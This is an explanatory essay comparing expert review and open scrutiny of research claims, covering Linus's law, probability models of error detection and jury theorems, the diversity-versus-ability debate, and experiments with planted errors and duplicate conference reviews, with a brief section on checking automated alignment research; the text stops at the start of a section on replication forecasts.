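# Expert review and open scrutiny of research claims

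## Two ways of checking research, and the steps every check goes through

Researchers are badly placed to find their own mistakes, because someone who wrote a wrong line in a proof or a program tends to reread it as the line they meant to write. So most fields have other people check the work, and they do this in two ways. In expert review, a small group chosen for skill or trustworthiness checks the work, often with access that others lack. For example, a drug regulator's statisticians go through a company's patient records, which the public may not see. In open scrutiny, authors publish the work and its supporting material so that anyone who wishes can check it, as when a mathematician posts a proof online and strangers look for flaws in it.

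The most important difference between expert review and open scrutiny is who picks the checkers. An editor or regulator who appoints a reviewer knows the reviewer's name and qualifications, and can follow up if the report is late. Someone who publishes a program knows only that people could read it. Openness also comes in degrees. A paper alone lets readers check the argument, while the data and code let them rerun the analysis and see whether they get the same numbers.

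### Forms in between

Much checking mixes the two, and journal refereeing is the most familiar case. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, part of the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), defines peer review as critical assessment by experts, who usually come from outside the journal's staff. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) tells editors to match those experts to the content of the manuscript. Refereeing is therefore a kind of expert review, but with limited access. Referees see the paper before everyone else, but seldom see much more of it than later readers will. Once the journal publishes the paper, anyone can check it. Some journals also publish the referees' reports, so anyone can judge how well the referees checked the paper.

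In an invited audit, the owner of a piece of work hires outside specialists and shows them what they need. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) argue in *Increased security through open source* that publishing a program's source code, the text that programmers write, lets users as well as owners hire an auditor of their choice, or several independent ones. Buyers of closed software depend on the occasional formal evaluation, which is expensive and covers only one version.

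Software companies use another hybrid, the bug bounty, to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. For example, a web shop might show you another customer's orders if you change one digit in the address bar. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities, so the shop might offer $500 to the first person who demonstrates this one. Anyone may take part, as in open scrutiny, but the company decides which reports are valid and how much to pay for them.

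### Linus's law

The best-known case for open scrutiny comes from software, and people usually quote it as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond (1997), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. The essay contrasts the cathedral style of building software, in which a small group works in isolation and releases nothing before it is ready, with the bazaar style, in which anyone can contribute. Raymond had long believed that something as important as an operating system needed the cathedral style, so Linux, the part-time work of several thousand people, shocked him.

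Raymond stated the law more fully and carefully in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. With enough co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out unfinished versions), he wrote, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone." He was describing people who ran each new Linux release, hit a failure while using it, and had the source code to trace the cause. In 1991 Torvalds sometimes put out more than one release a day. Strangers who read finished code in search of a flaw that has never caused trouble have a different task. Later writers stretched the law to cover that case too, which often includes vulnerabilities, because a program with a security hole can run well for years.

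Raymond argues that having many contributors helps partly because they select themselves. Anyone who has learned how the program works and produced a plausible fix has already passed several filters. Contributors also bring different tools and habits, so a bug that baffles the developer may be easy for one of them. They hardly need to talk to one another, which matters because of Brooks's law, the old rule of software management that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The delay comes from communication, since N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. In a chapter added in 2000, Raymond replied that in open projects this burden falls only on a small core, typically one to three developers. The testers and contributors around it, often hundreds of them, send their reports to the core and mostly ignore each other.

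The same chapter has a better argument, about hard bugs. A subtle error can produce many different symptoms, and several trails lead from a symptom back to the cause. Some are short and some very long, and nobody can tell in advance which are which. However skilled, a developer who tries them one at a time is as likely to start on a long trail as a short one, but if a hundred people try them in parallel, somebody will probably find a short one early. Raymond conceded that skill and familiarity with the code matter more for simple bugs that anyone can reproduce, so even on his account the crowd's advantage depends on the kind of error.

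Raymond's evidence for the law was weaker than his explanation of how it works. He argued that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, and it had not. But Linux also had Torvalds, whom Raymond credited with a sixth sense for avoiding bugs, and a core group that the changes passed through. Good maintainers would explain Linux's survival about as well as a large crowd does.

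Torvalds objected to Raymond's first version of the law, which said that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". He answered that the person who understands and fixes a problem is usually not the person who found it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction. It divides what the law treated as one step into two, finding a problem and then understanding and fixing it. For research in general, it makes sense to divide the process further.

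### From access to correction

For a check to remove an error, people have to complete six steps:

1. Someone other than the author can see the work, including the part that holds the error.
2. That person actually reads it.
3. The reader notices the error.
4. The reader reports it to somebody who can act.
5. The recipient believes the report.
6. Somebody corrects the error, and the correction reaches those who rely on the work.

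If any step fails, the error remains, and extra effort at another step doesn't make up for it. A thousand careful readers cannot find a mistake in a data file that the researchers never shared. Even readers with access may not be checking the right material. Hoepman and Jacobs point out that a user who has read a program's source code has no direct guarantee that the version running on the machine came from that code. A reader of a scientific paper has the same problem if the published script differs from the one that produced the results.

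Expert review is more likely to fail because reviewers miss an error than because they don't read the work or aren't believed. They have agreed to read it, and whoever appointed them is inclined to believe what they report. But two or three people bring only two or three backgrounds, and reviewers who trained in the same field may share a blind spot with each other and with the author. Review can also fail if the owner of the work controls what the reviewers see, or if the only party able to fix an error doesn't want to. Closed software shows how much can depend on a few people. Hoepman and Jacobs recall that source code for some of Diebold's voting machines got onto the internet, and that researchers who then studied it found dreadful programming errors and vulnerabilities. They also note that only the producer of a closed program can release a patch to correct its code. If the company has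 gone out of business, users may know about a flaw but have no way to get it fixed.

Open scrutiny provides access, but the check tends to stop at the next step, reading. Hoepman and Jacobs strongly favour open code, yet they concede that publishing it does not guarantee that any qualified person will look, whereas attackers surely will. Programmer Jeff Atwood writes in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* that most of the eyes on a program belong to users who never see its code. He adds that understanding someone else's code takes more work than writing your own, and that only a tiny fraction of programmers have the background to audit it for security. His example is Heartbleed, a security flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for two years.

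A crowd should be good at noticing problems if enough people look, but a reader who notices one still has to report it in a useful form. Raymond observed that users who have not read the source code describe surface symptoms, leave out the background and rarely give a reliable way to reproduce the failure. A tester who can point to a particular line saves the developer most of the work. Some people who find a vulnerability may keep it secret so that they can go on using it, and Atwood worries that bounties give people a reason to withhold a discovery until they can collect a larger payment.

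Then somebody has to believe the report, and openness creates extra work at this step. A false report is a reported error that turns out not to be one. For instance, someone warns that a website is exposing its encryption key, but the key is the public half, which the site is supposed to hand out. Triage is sorting incoming reports to decide which are real and which matter most. A maintainer doing triage might discard the message about the public key, leave a misspelt menu for later and start on a report of leaked customer orders. Atwood complained of supposedly serious security reports that were worth very little, some of them from people who did not understand what an attacker could exploit but argued at length because their payment depended on it. He wanted someone to vet reports and confirm that the problem was repeatable before developers saw them. That puts a small trusted group back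 in the middle of open scrutiny, much like Raymond's core of one to three developers.

Errors are easier to correct under open scrutiny, at least for software. Users can fix a bug themselves and send the patch to a central repository, where everyone else can get it. Research claims have nothing quite like this, because although a journal can print a correction, people who have already built on the paper may never see it.

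### Automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents do this work. These agents are programs built on language models that can carry out long tasks with little help. In one such project, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company gave nine copies of its model Claude a workspace each, a shared forum, a store for code and a server that scored their ideas. People chose the problem and the measure of success, while the copies proposed methods, ran experiments, analysed the results and posted their findings for one another. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates experimental work like this from conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and from direct work on making a particular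 system more aligned. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, sketch how the division of labour may shift from an early stage, in which people set the targets and judge what the results imply, to a later one, in which agents devise whole new lines of research and people act more like a funding body looking over the output of a grant.

The first difficulty in checking this research is its quantity. Carlsmith stresses in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that human researchers are slow and scarce, while Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that their agents produce far more methods than a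 person could check by rerunning them, so they require a short explanatory paper for each method before any training begins. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human code review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read as fast as Claude writes. Opening the work to everyone might supply the missing readers, but much of it happens inside companies. Some of it is released, including Wen and colleagues' code and datasets. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks of a few days' length. By the company's count, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, its research teams had reached 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. OpenAI also argues that the public needs to understand how such systems drive research inside the labs, but outsiders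 mostly know only what the companies decide to publish about it.

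## What probability models say about adding reviewers

Suppose a paper contains one particular mistake, say a wrong sign in an equation. The detection probability, written p, is the chance that one reviewer who examines the paper notices it, so that reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p. Now let n reviewers work independently, meaning that one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about whether the next will miss too. They all miss the mistake with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is

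1 − (1 − p)^n

In this example with invented numbers, a journal sends a paper with a sign error to three experts, who each have a 30% chance of noticing it. All three miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one finds it 66% of the time. If the author instead posts the paper online and 200 casual readers each have a 0.5% chance of noticing the error, they all miss it with probability 0.995^200 ≈ 0.367, so at least one finds it 63% of the time.

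A large crowd of weak readers can therefore roughly match a small panel of strong ones, and to that extent the arithmetic supports Linus's law. With these values, one expert is about as effective as 71 casual readers. In both groups, each additional reader adds less than the one before. The first expert adds 30 percentage points, the second 21 and the third about 15, and reaching 95% would take nine experts or about 600 casual readers.

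### How each figure falls

The 63% assumes that all 200 people read the paper. If only 40 do, the figure drops to 18%. The result is also very sensitive to p, which is hard to estimate when it is so small. If each reader's chance is 0.002, all 200 find the mistake only 33% of the time. Shawn Hernan, a program manager at Microsoft, doubted both numbers for open-source software in a blog post that Slashdot's *Are All Bugs Shallow?* quotes, writing that most people outside a project's core group lack the necessary debugging skills and that "the vast numbers of 'eyeballs' apparently do not exist."

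The experts will presumably read the paper, but if they share a blind spot, their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes. Adding reviewers then helps less than it would if they were independent. If 30% of the errors in papers like this one involve a statistical method that none of the three experts learned, together they miss all of those errors and still find 66% of the rest, which is 0.7 × 66%, or 46%, of all errors. Hiring more experts with the same training cannot raise that figure above 70%.

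The panel's detection rate depends on which errors the 30% detection probability covers. The 46% figure assumes that it covers only the errors the experts are able to see. If 30% is instead an average over all errors, including the invisible ones, then each expert finds about 43% of the visible errors and the panel finds 57% of all errors, which is still well below 66%. In general, using an average detection probability overstates how many errors a group will find whenever some errors are much harder than others for everyone in the group.

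The crowd's figure also depends on triage. If a project's maintainers can read only a quarter of the reports, and can't tell the true one from the others before reading them, the crowd's 63% falls to 16%. This assumes that the error is reported only once. If everyone who found it sent a separate report, the maintainers could have more than one chance to see it, and the figure would be 22%. An editor with three referees' reports can read them all.

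The two methods do better together than these figures suggest because they fail for different reasons. Adding only the 40 people who actually read the paper to the three experts with the shared blind spot would raise the figure from 46% to 56%. If all 200 people read it, the figure would be 80%. Both results assume that readers are as likely to notice the errors the experts cannot see as any others, and that somebody reads their reports.

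### Judging whether a claim is true

Only one reviewer needs to spot a sign error, because the others can confirm it in a minute once they are shown it. Many questions about research are harder to settle, such as whether the sample supports the conclusion or whether a reported error is real. A reviewer who answers such a question correctly may be in the minority, so the reviewers' combined opinion has to be reliable.

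The French mathematician Condorcet published the standard result in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and members are right or wrong independently of each other, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and the probability approaches 1. Similarly, a coin weighted slightly towards heads will almost certainly have landed heads more often than tails after enough tosses.

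With p below one half, the same arithmetic runs backwards:

| Number voting | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding a voter who is more often wrong than right makes a group's verdict worse, but adding a reader to a search for an error never lowers the chance that somebody finds it. A reader with a tiny probability of detecting the error adds little to the search.

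Sometimes every member of a group has a less than one-half chance of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. People may be right about most trials and still be wrong about most of these. For reviewers, the equivalent might be a contaminated data set that looks clean. Since nobody knows beforehand which questions are misleading, the choice of group size has to allow for both misleading and ordinary questions.

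Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, used simulations and mathematical analysis to study such mixtures of easy and hard tasks. They found that average accuracy is often highest for groups of moderate size. To see why, suppose that reviewers are right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. One reviewer is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 63% of the time, because it gains more on the easy questions than it loses on the hard ones. In larger groups, accuracy on the easy questions can rise only a little further, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling, so a majority of 101 is right only 51% of the time. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), a news article about Galesic's research, puts the best size for such either-or decisions at around five to seven.

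### How many independent opinions a group holds

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that votes are independent, which secret ballots don't guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are independent just because the voters don't influence each other. Reviewers who never speak to each other will still tend to be wrong about the same claims if they have read the same misleading data or learned the same methods. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that a huge group becomes infallible, but finds it plausible that larger groups are more reliable.

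A simple formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose that several judges estimate a number, say the size of a drug's effect, and somebody averages their answers. If each judge's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters) and the errors are independent, the average of n judges has variance σ²/n. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance of the average is larger, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Now ask how many independent judges would have given an average just as good. The answer is the effective number of independent judges,

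n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large n gets. With a correlation of 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, ten to 2.7, and a hundred to 3.3, which is almost the limit. Ten judges with a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3, so it would be better to ask them than the hundred. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the general case and concluded that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

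The formula is less exact for votes than for averages, but researchers use it for both. For instance, the 21 language-model judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. To use the formula on human reviewers, you would need records of the same people judging the same questions, whose correct answers later became known. Without those records, ρ is a guess, and a small change in that guess changes the result more than a large change in the number of reviewers.

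### Select crowds

The models so far assume that every judge in a group is equally good. If judges differ, someone has to decide whether to follow the best one, average them all or do something in between. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested the option in between, which they later called a select crowd. This means ranking the judges by past accuracy and averaging the answers of the top few, usually three to six.

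Following the single best judge is risky because one good period can be mostly luck. *The Wall Street Journal* surveys a panel of about 50 economists, and Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. Using a group of top performers spreads that risk, and their errors partly cancel because some will guess too high and others too low.

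Mannes and colleagues compared the methods on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. Copying whoever had been most accurate in the last period cut error by 15% relative to the average forecaster on the panel. Averaging the whole panel cut it by 21%. Averaging the top few forecasters from the last period cut it by 26%, and a group of three was enough to beat the whole panel's average.

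The advantage of a small, select group depends on good evidence of who is accurate. The same researchers also analysed 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices from laboratory studies. When they ranked people by their most recent answer alone, no small group beat the average of everyone, but groups of seven did when the ranking used each person's whole record. People also misjudge how much averaging helps. In a separate test, 80 students spent 24 rounds choosing which of 11 economists to rely on, and only 16 did better than they would have by averaging all 11 every time.

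Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a later analysis of the same survey of forecasters, in which Soll and colleagues ranked economists by their performance over the previous five quarters. The average forecast of the top ten beat that of the full panel, and adding more forecasters to the ten made the average worse. This is the best quantitative support here for a small expert group, but it applies to estimating numbers. When reviewers are looking for a flaw in a proof, the only benefit of dropping the weaker readers is fewer false reports, and the group loses whatever those readers might have noticed.

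A project can rely on a few people without excluding everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *Wanted* that in DAGGRE, a forecasting project open to thousands of people, most of the value came from a few dozen, who might not be the people you would have picked from their CVs. An open project can give more weight to the participants who turn out to be right, but only if someone records who was right.

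### Does diversity beat ability?

A select crowd is chosen by ranking people individually. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) argues that this can produce a bad team, because the top-ranked people may all work in the same way. The paper contains a computer simulation and a theorem, and readers have often confused the two.

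In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and problem solvers search for high values. Each solver is a list of three step lengths. For example, the solver (1, 4, 11) checks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a team, each solver starts from the point where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value.

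Hong and Page ranked all the solvers with steps of up to 12, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the team of top solvers reached an average value of 92.56 and the random team 94.53. The random team did better, even though its members were individually worse, because the top solvers had similar step lengths and tended to get stuck at the same points.

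The theorem is more abstract and assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that one solver is better on average than all the others, and that whenever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it. Under these assumptions, a randomly drawn team beats a team of the best individuals for some group sizes. The last assumption is close to Raymond's claim that each problem will be obvious to someone, so a defender of Linus's law can't use the theorem as evidence for that claim.

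In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both parts. Thompson gave a counterexample to the published theorem, showing that it fails if two different solutions can have equal values. An extra assumption easily fixes this, but Thompson argued that the repaired theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die, who together always find the best solution. A random team picked by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the 50 best results are kept, the team will be 50 copies of the top solver, and it will sometimes get stuck because copies add nothing. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers with a single solver, and it would apply to hiring only if applicants could be duplicated.

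Thompson reproduced the result of Hong and Page's simulation but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should have done best, but the teams Thompson built to have the highest possible score on their measure of diversity did worse than the typical random team.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that most of these criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem holds, but saw value in the point about randomness. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defended diversity as the explanation of the simulation's results and attributed the problem to how people measure diversity. The original measure compares two lists position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, though they contain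 the same three steps.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, tried another measure, the number of different step lengths among a team's members. Teams they built to have as many as possible clearly beat the random ones, which is strong evidence against Thompson's explanation. The paper also confirmed the original result, with nine random solvers beating the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

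But the same paper found a more serious problem with using the result against experts. When the values on the circles are random, the solvers who do best on one circle do no better than others on the next, so their success is due to luck, not expertise. When Grim and colleagues made the values change more smoothly from point to point, good performance began to carry over between problems, and the team of top performers won. The margin was small, about 0.760 to 0.756 on a scale of 0 to 1 in one setting. Random teams took the lead again when the researchers allowed a wider range of step lengths, and increasing the team size also favoured random teams.

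Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, examined why the random teams had done so well. In nearly half of the cases, the members of a random team of ten together had all twelve possible steps, so the team was simply trying everything. They accepted the proof of the theorem but called it "a relatively weak existence claim" with little bearing on any real team. When they gave the problem a pattern that skilled solvers could exploit, teams chosen for ability did better when teams were small and problems simpler, while random teams had a slight advantage when teams were large and problems complex. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, went further and sided with Thompson. He objected that the theorem's assumptions make the random team always agree on the correct answer, and proved an alternative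 theorem, without clones, in which ability beats diversity.

Thompson seems to have been right about the theorem and wrong about the simulation. Conor Mayo-Wilson, commenting on the debate, explained well the modest point that remains. A track coach picking a relay team should take the fastest runners, and many people assume that every team works like that. Hong and Page showed that this assumption isn't guaranteed to be true by definition.

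The idea of coverage helps an editor choose reviewers. A third referee who checks a proof line by line, as the first two did, may add less than a somewhat weaker one who tests the result on numerical examples. In the worked example, the editor would want someone who can find the 30% of errors that the others can't. A large crowd may happen to include such a person, but an editor who knows what the first two referees are likely to miss can look for one.

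### Can Linus's law be wrong?

Some critics say that Linus's law isn't a claim about the world, because no missed bug could count against it. If a bug goes unfound, people can always say that there were not enough eyeballs. A commenter under jfruh's *2014: The Year We Learned How Vulnerable Third-Party Code Libraries Are*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, recalled hearing this argument from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel.

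The detection formula shows that the objection is correct about the slogan. As long as p is above zero and readers are independent, the probability of detection, 1 − (1 − p)^n, approaches 1 as the number of readers n grows. "Enough" eyeballs will therefore find the bug by arithmetic, whether enough means 50 people or 50 million. The only exception would be a bug that nobody could ever notice, and the fact that nobody has noticed a bug yet doesn't show that nobody could.

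Defenders of the law have answered in the way Meyer described. In 2015, after several damaging flaws had come to light in open-source code, Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation said, "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," as Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) reports. He may well have been right, and someone could check his claim about n by finding out how many people had read the code. The claim is an empty excuse only if the missed bug is the only evidence that too few people looked.

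Other commenters on Slashdot argued that "shallow" means easy to fix, so a bug that goes unnoticed for years and then gets a patch within days is not a counterexample. This version is testable because projects record the dates of bug reports and fixes. But it no longer includes the claim most people take from the law, that publishing code gets its errors found.

The claim that a larger share of a work's errors will be found in a given time when more people actually read it can be tested, provided somebody counts the readers before knowing the result. If each reader independently has a 0.005 probability of finding a given error in that time, going from 40 readers to 80 should raise the share found from 18% to 33%. A rise to only 22% would suggest that the new readers mostly repeat what the first 40 did, or are less skilled. If the share didn't rise at all in a large enough test, the claim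 would be false for the kind of error tested.

Such a test needs the total number of errors, including those nobody has found, and the number of people who actually searched for them. Both are hard to get. Researchers can know the total if they planted the errors themselves. A bug bounty, for example, records everyone who sends in a valid report, but not the people who searched and found nothing.

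The test should also allow for new errors introduced while people look for old ones. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) noted that Raymond's law assumes that changes to a program don't create problems faster than people solve them. The post also pointed out that Raymond's longer wording doesn't limit the law to open source, since a company can recruit many testers too. Comparing bug counts in open and closed programs is therefore a poor test of the law unless somebody has counted the readers and testers of both.

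## Experiments with planted errors, duplicate reviews and replication forecasts

Some researchers have planted errors in a paper, sent it out for review and counted how many the reviewers mentioned. This gives a direct estimate of the detection probability, for which the examples above used made-up values.

### Nine major errors in a medical paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tried this on reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each report. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, roughly half of those the team had considered. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal didn't pay them.

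*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported that reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Each reviewer therefore had roughly a 30% chance of noticing a given major error, which is also the figure assumed for the three experts in the earlier example. Reviewers found only about one in five of the minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

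Some major errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance had influenced who got which treatment. More than 60% of those who rejected the papers spotted it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors to do with the study's context. Because the errors varied so much in how hard they were to find, three reviewers working independently would find less than the 66% in the earlier example.

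The trial mainly tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-study package and a control group got nothing. On the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average and the self-study group 3.14, against 2.13 for the controls. By the third paper, about six months later, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well reviewers had done at the start. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the later averages are probably higher than they would be for reviewers in general.

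The researchers raised the possibility that reviewers stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. This is a reasonable way to review, since an editor who is going to reject a paper anyway loses little if the report omits its other flaws. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, advise reviewers who find a truly fatal flaw to describe it and stop there. But stopping early for this reason can't explain the errors missed by reviewers who didn't recommend rejection. About a quarter of the control group didn't recommend rejecting the second paper. Across the trial, reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation.

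### Thirty-nine contradictions in a published trial

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by using a published paper that already contradicted itself. That paper reported a trial of stem cells for heart failure. One of its tables gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7, and some patients were apparently examined at follow-up after they had died. It had passed peer review, and after critics complained, the journal had the statistics reviewed again and stood by the paper.

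Cole and colleagues asked 260 people in seven countries, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The average reader found fewer than two of the 39 discrepancies, missing 95.3% of them. Of all the readers, 62% found none, and 82% missed even the most noticeable one. The scoring was generous, since a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all the discrepancies of that type in that table.

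This experiment is closer to open scrutiny than to refereeing, because its many readers had mixed skills and spent a median of 20 minutes on the task. Half were medical students, who presumably lowered the overall score, but the median score among the other readers was also zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

The researchers had studied the paper at length and listed 37 discrepancies before the experiment began. The readers found two more, but none of the 260 noticed that the paper's numbers implied a patient with a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale that runs from 1 to 4. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to see, the chance of all 260 readers missing this one would have been less than one in 200,000. It must therefore have been much harder to spot than average, and Cole and colleagues think that it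 may take hundreds or thousands of readers to find a particular discrepancy.

### Security flaws in code

Software reviewers also miss many flaws. Researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application by hand, and none of them found all seven of its known vulnerabilities. More experienced developers weren't reliably better at finding them. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a project that ignored the people who send the most false reports might lose some of its best finders.

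Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how much reviewers' familiarity with a type of flaw affects whether they find it. In their online experiment, 146 people, most of them professional developers, reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random, both caused by the program's failure to check what users typed. One was an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into an input field. The other let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days, so that the system paid the employee instead of charging for them.

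Of the 80 people who got the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who got the negative holidays. The textbook flaw was therefore about three times as likely to be found. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the number who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it). Differences in effort don't seem to explain the result, because the researchers had also put an ordinary bug in both versions, and about half of each group found it.

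The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 people found it, so they had the necessary knowledge but hadn't been thinking about security. The other 60 still missed it, even though they knew there was something to find.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) later tested the effect of instructions directly in *Less is More*, randomly dividing 150 participants into four groups. One group simply reviewed the code, and another was asked to look for security problems. The other two got the same request plus a checklist, either a general one or a short one written for the flaws in this code. The researchers reported that asking people to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist significantly improved the results further.

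The eightfold figure could be a ratio of probabilities or of odds. A probability can rise eightfold only if it starts at 12.5% or lower. If the figure is a ratio of odds, like the sevenfold one in the earlier experiment, detection could have risen from 20% to 67%, for example. Either would be a far larger effect than a day of training had on the *BMJ*'s reviewers. But the two experiments tested different things. Code reviewers usually check whether a program works, so a request to think about security gave them a new task, whereas the *BMJ*'s reviewers already knew to look for weaknesses in a trial.

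### When two committees review the same paper

In another kind of experiment, two separate groups review the same work and researchers compare their decisions. Nobody needs to plant an error or know the right answer. The best-known examples come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions.

In 2014 the programme chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them.

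That may sound low, but two committees that both reject most papers will often agree by chance. Suppose that each accepts 23% of papers at random. They disagree when the first accepts and the second rejects, or the other way round, which happens with probability

2 × 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.35

The committees therefore disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by deciding at random. If the disagreements split evenly, each committee accepted some papers that the other rejected, amounting to about 11.5% of all the papers they both reviewed. Those papers were about half of what each committee accepted, so a second run of the conference would have replaced about half the programme.

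This doesn't measure whether peer review can find errors, though people often cite it as evidence that it can't. Both committees might notice the same weakness in a paper, and one might accept it anyway because the idea is interesting. With far more decent papers than places, many decisions depend on taste. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 was subjective. They also found that the conference had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising the best. Scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that were published elsewhere.

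Agreement between committees doesn't prove that they checked a paper carefully, either. If both accept a paper with a wrong sign in its main equation, their decisions count as consistent in the experiment. In the *BMJ* trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

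To test reviewers' judgement rather than their ability to spot errors, researchers need claims that someone later checks. Replication projects provide such claims because a new team repeats a published experiment, usually with more participants, to see whether the effect appears again. Other people can forecast the results before they are known.

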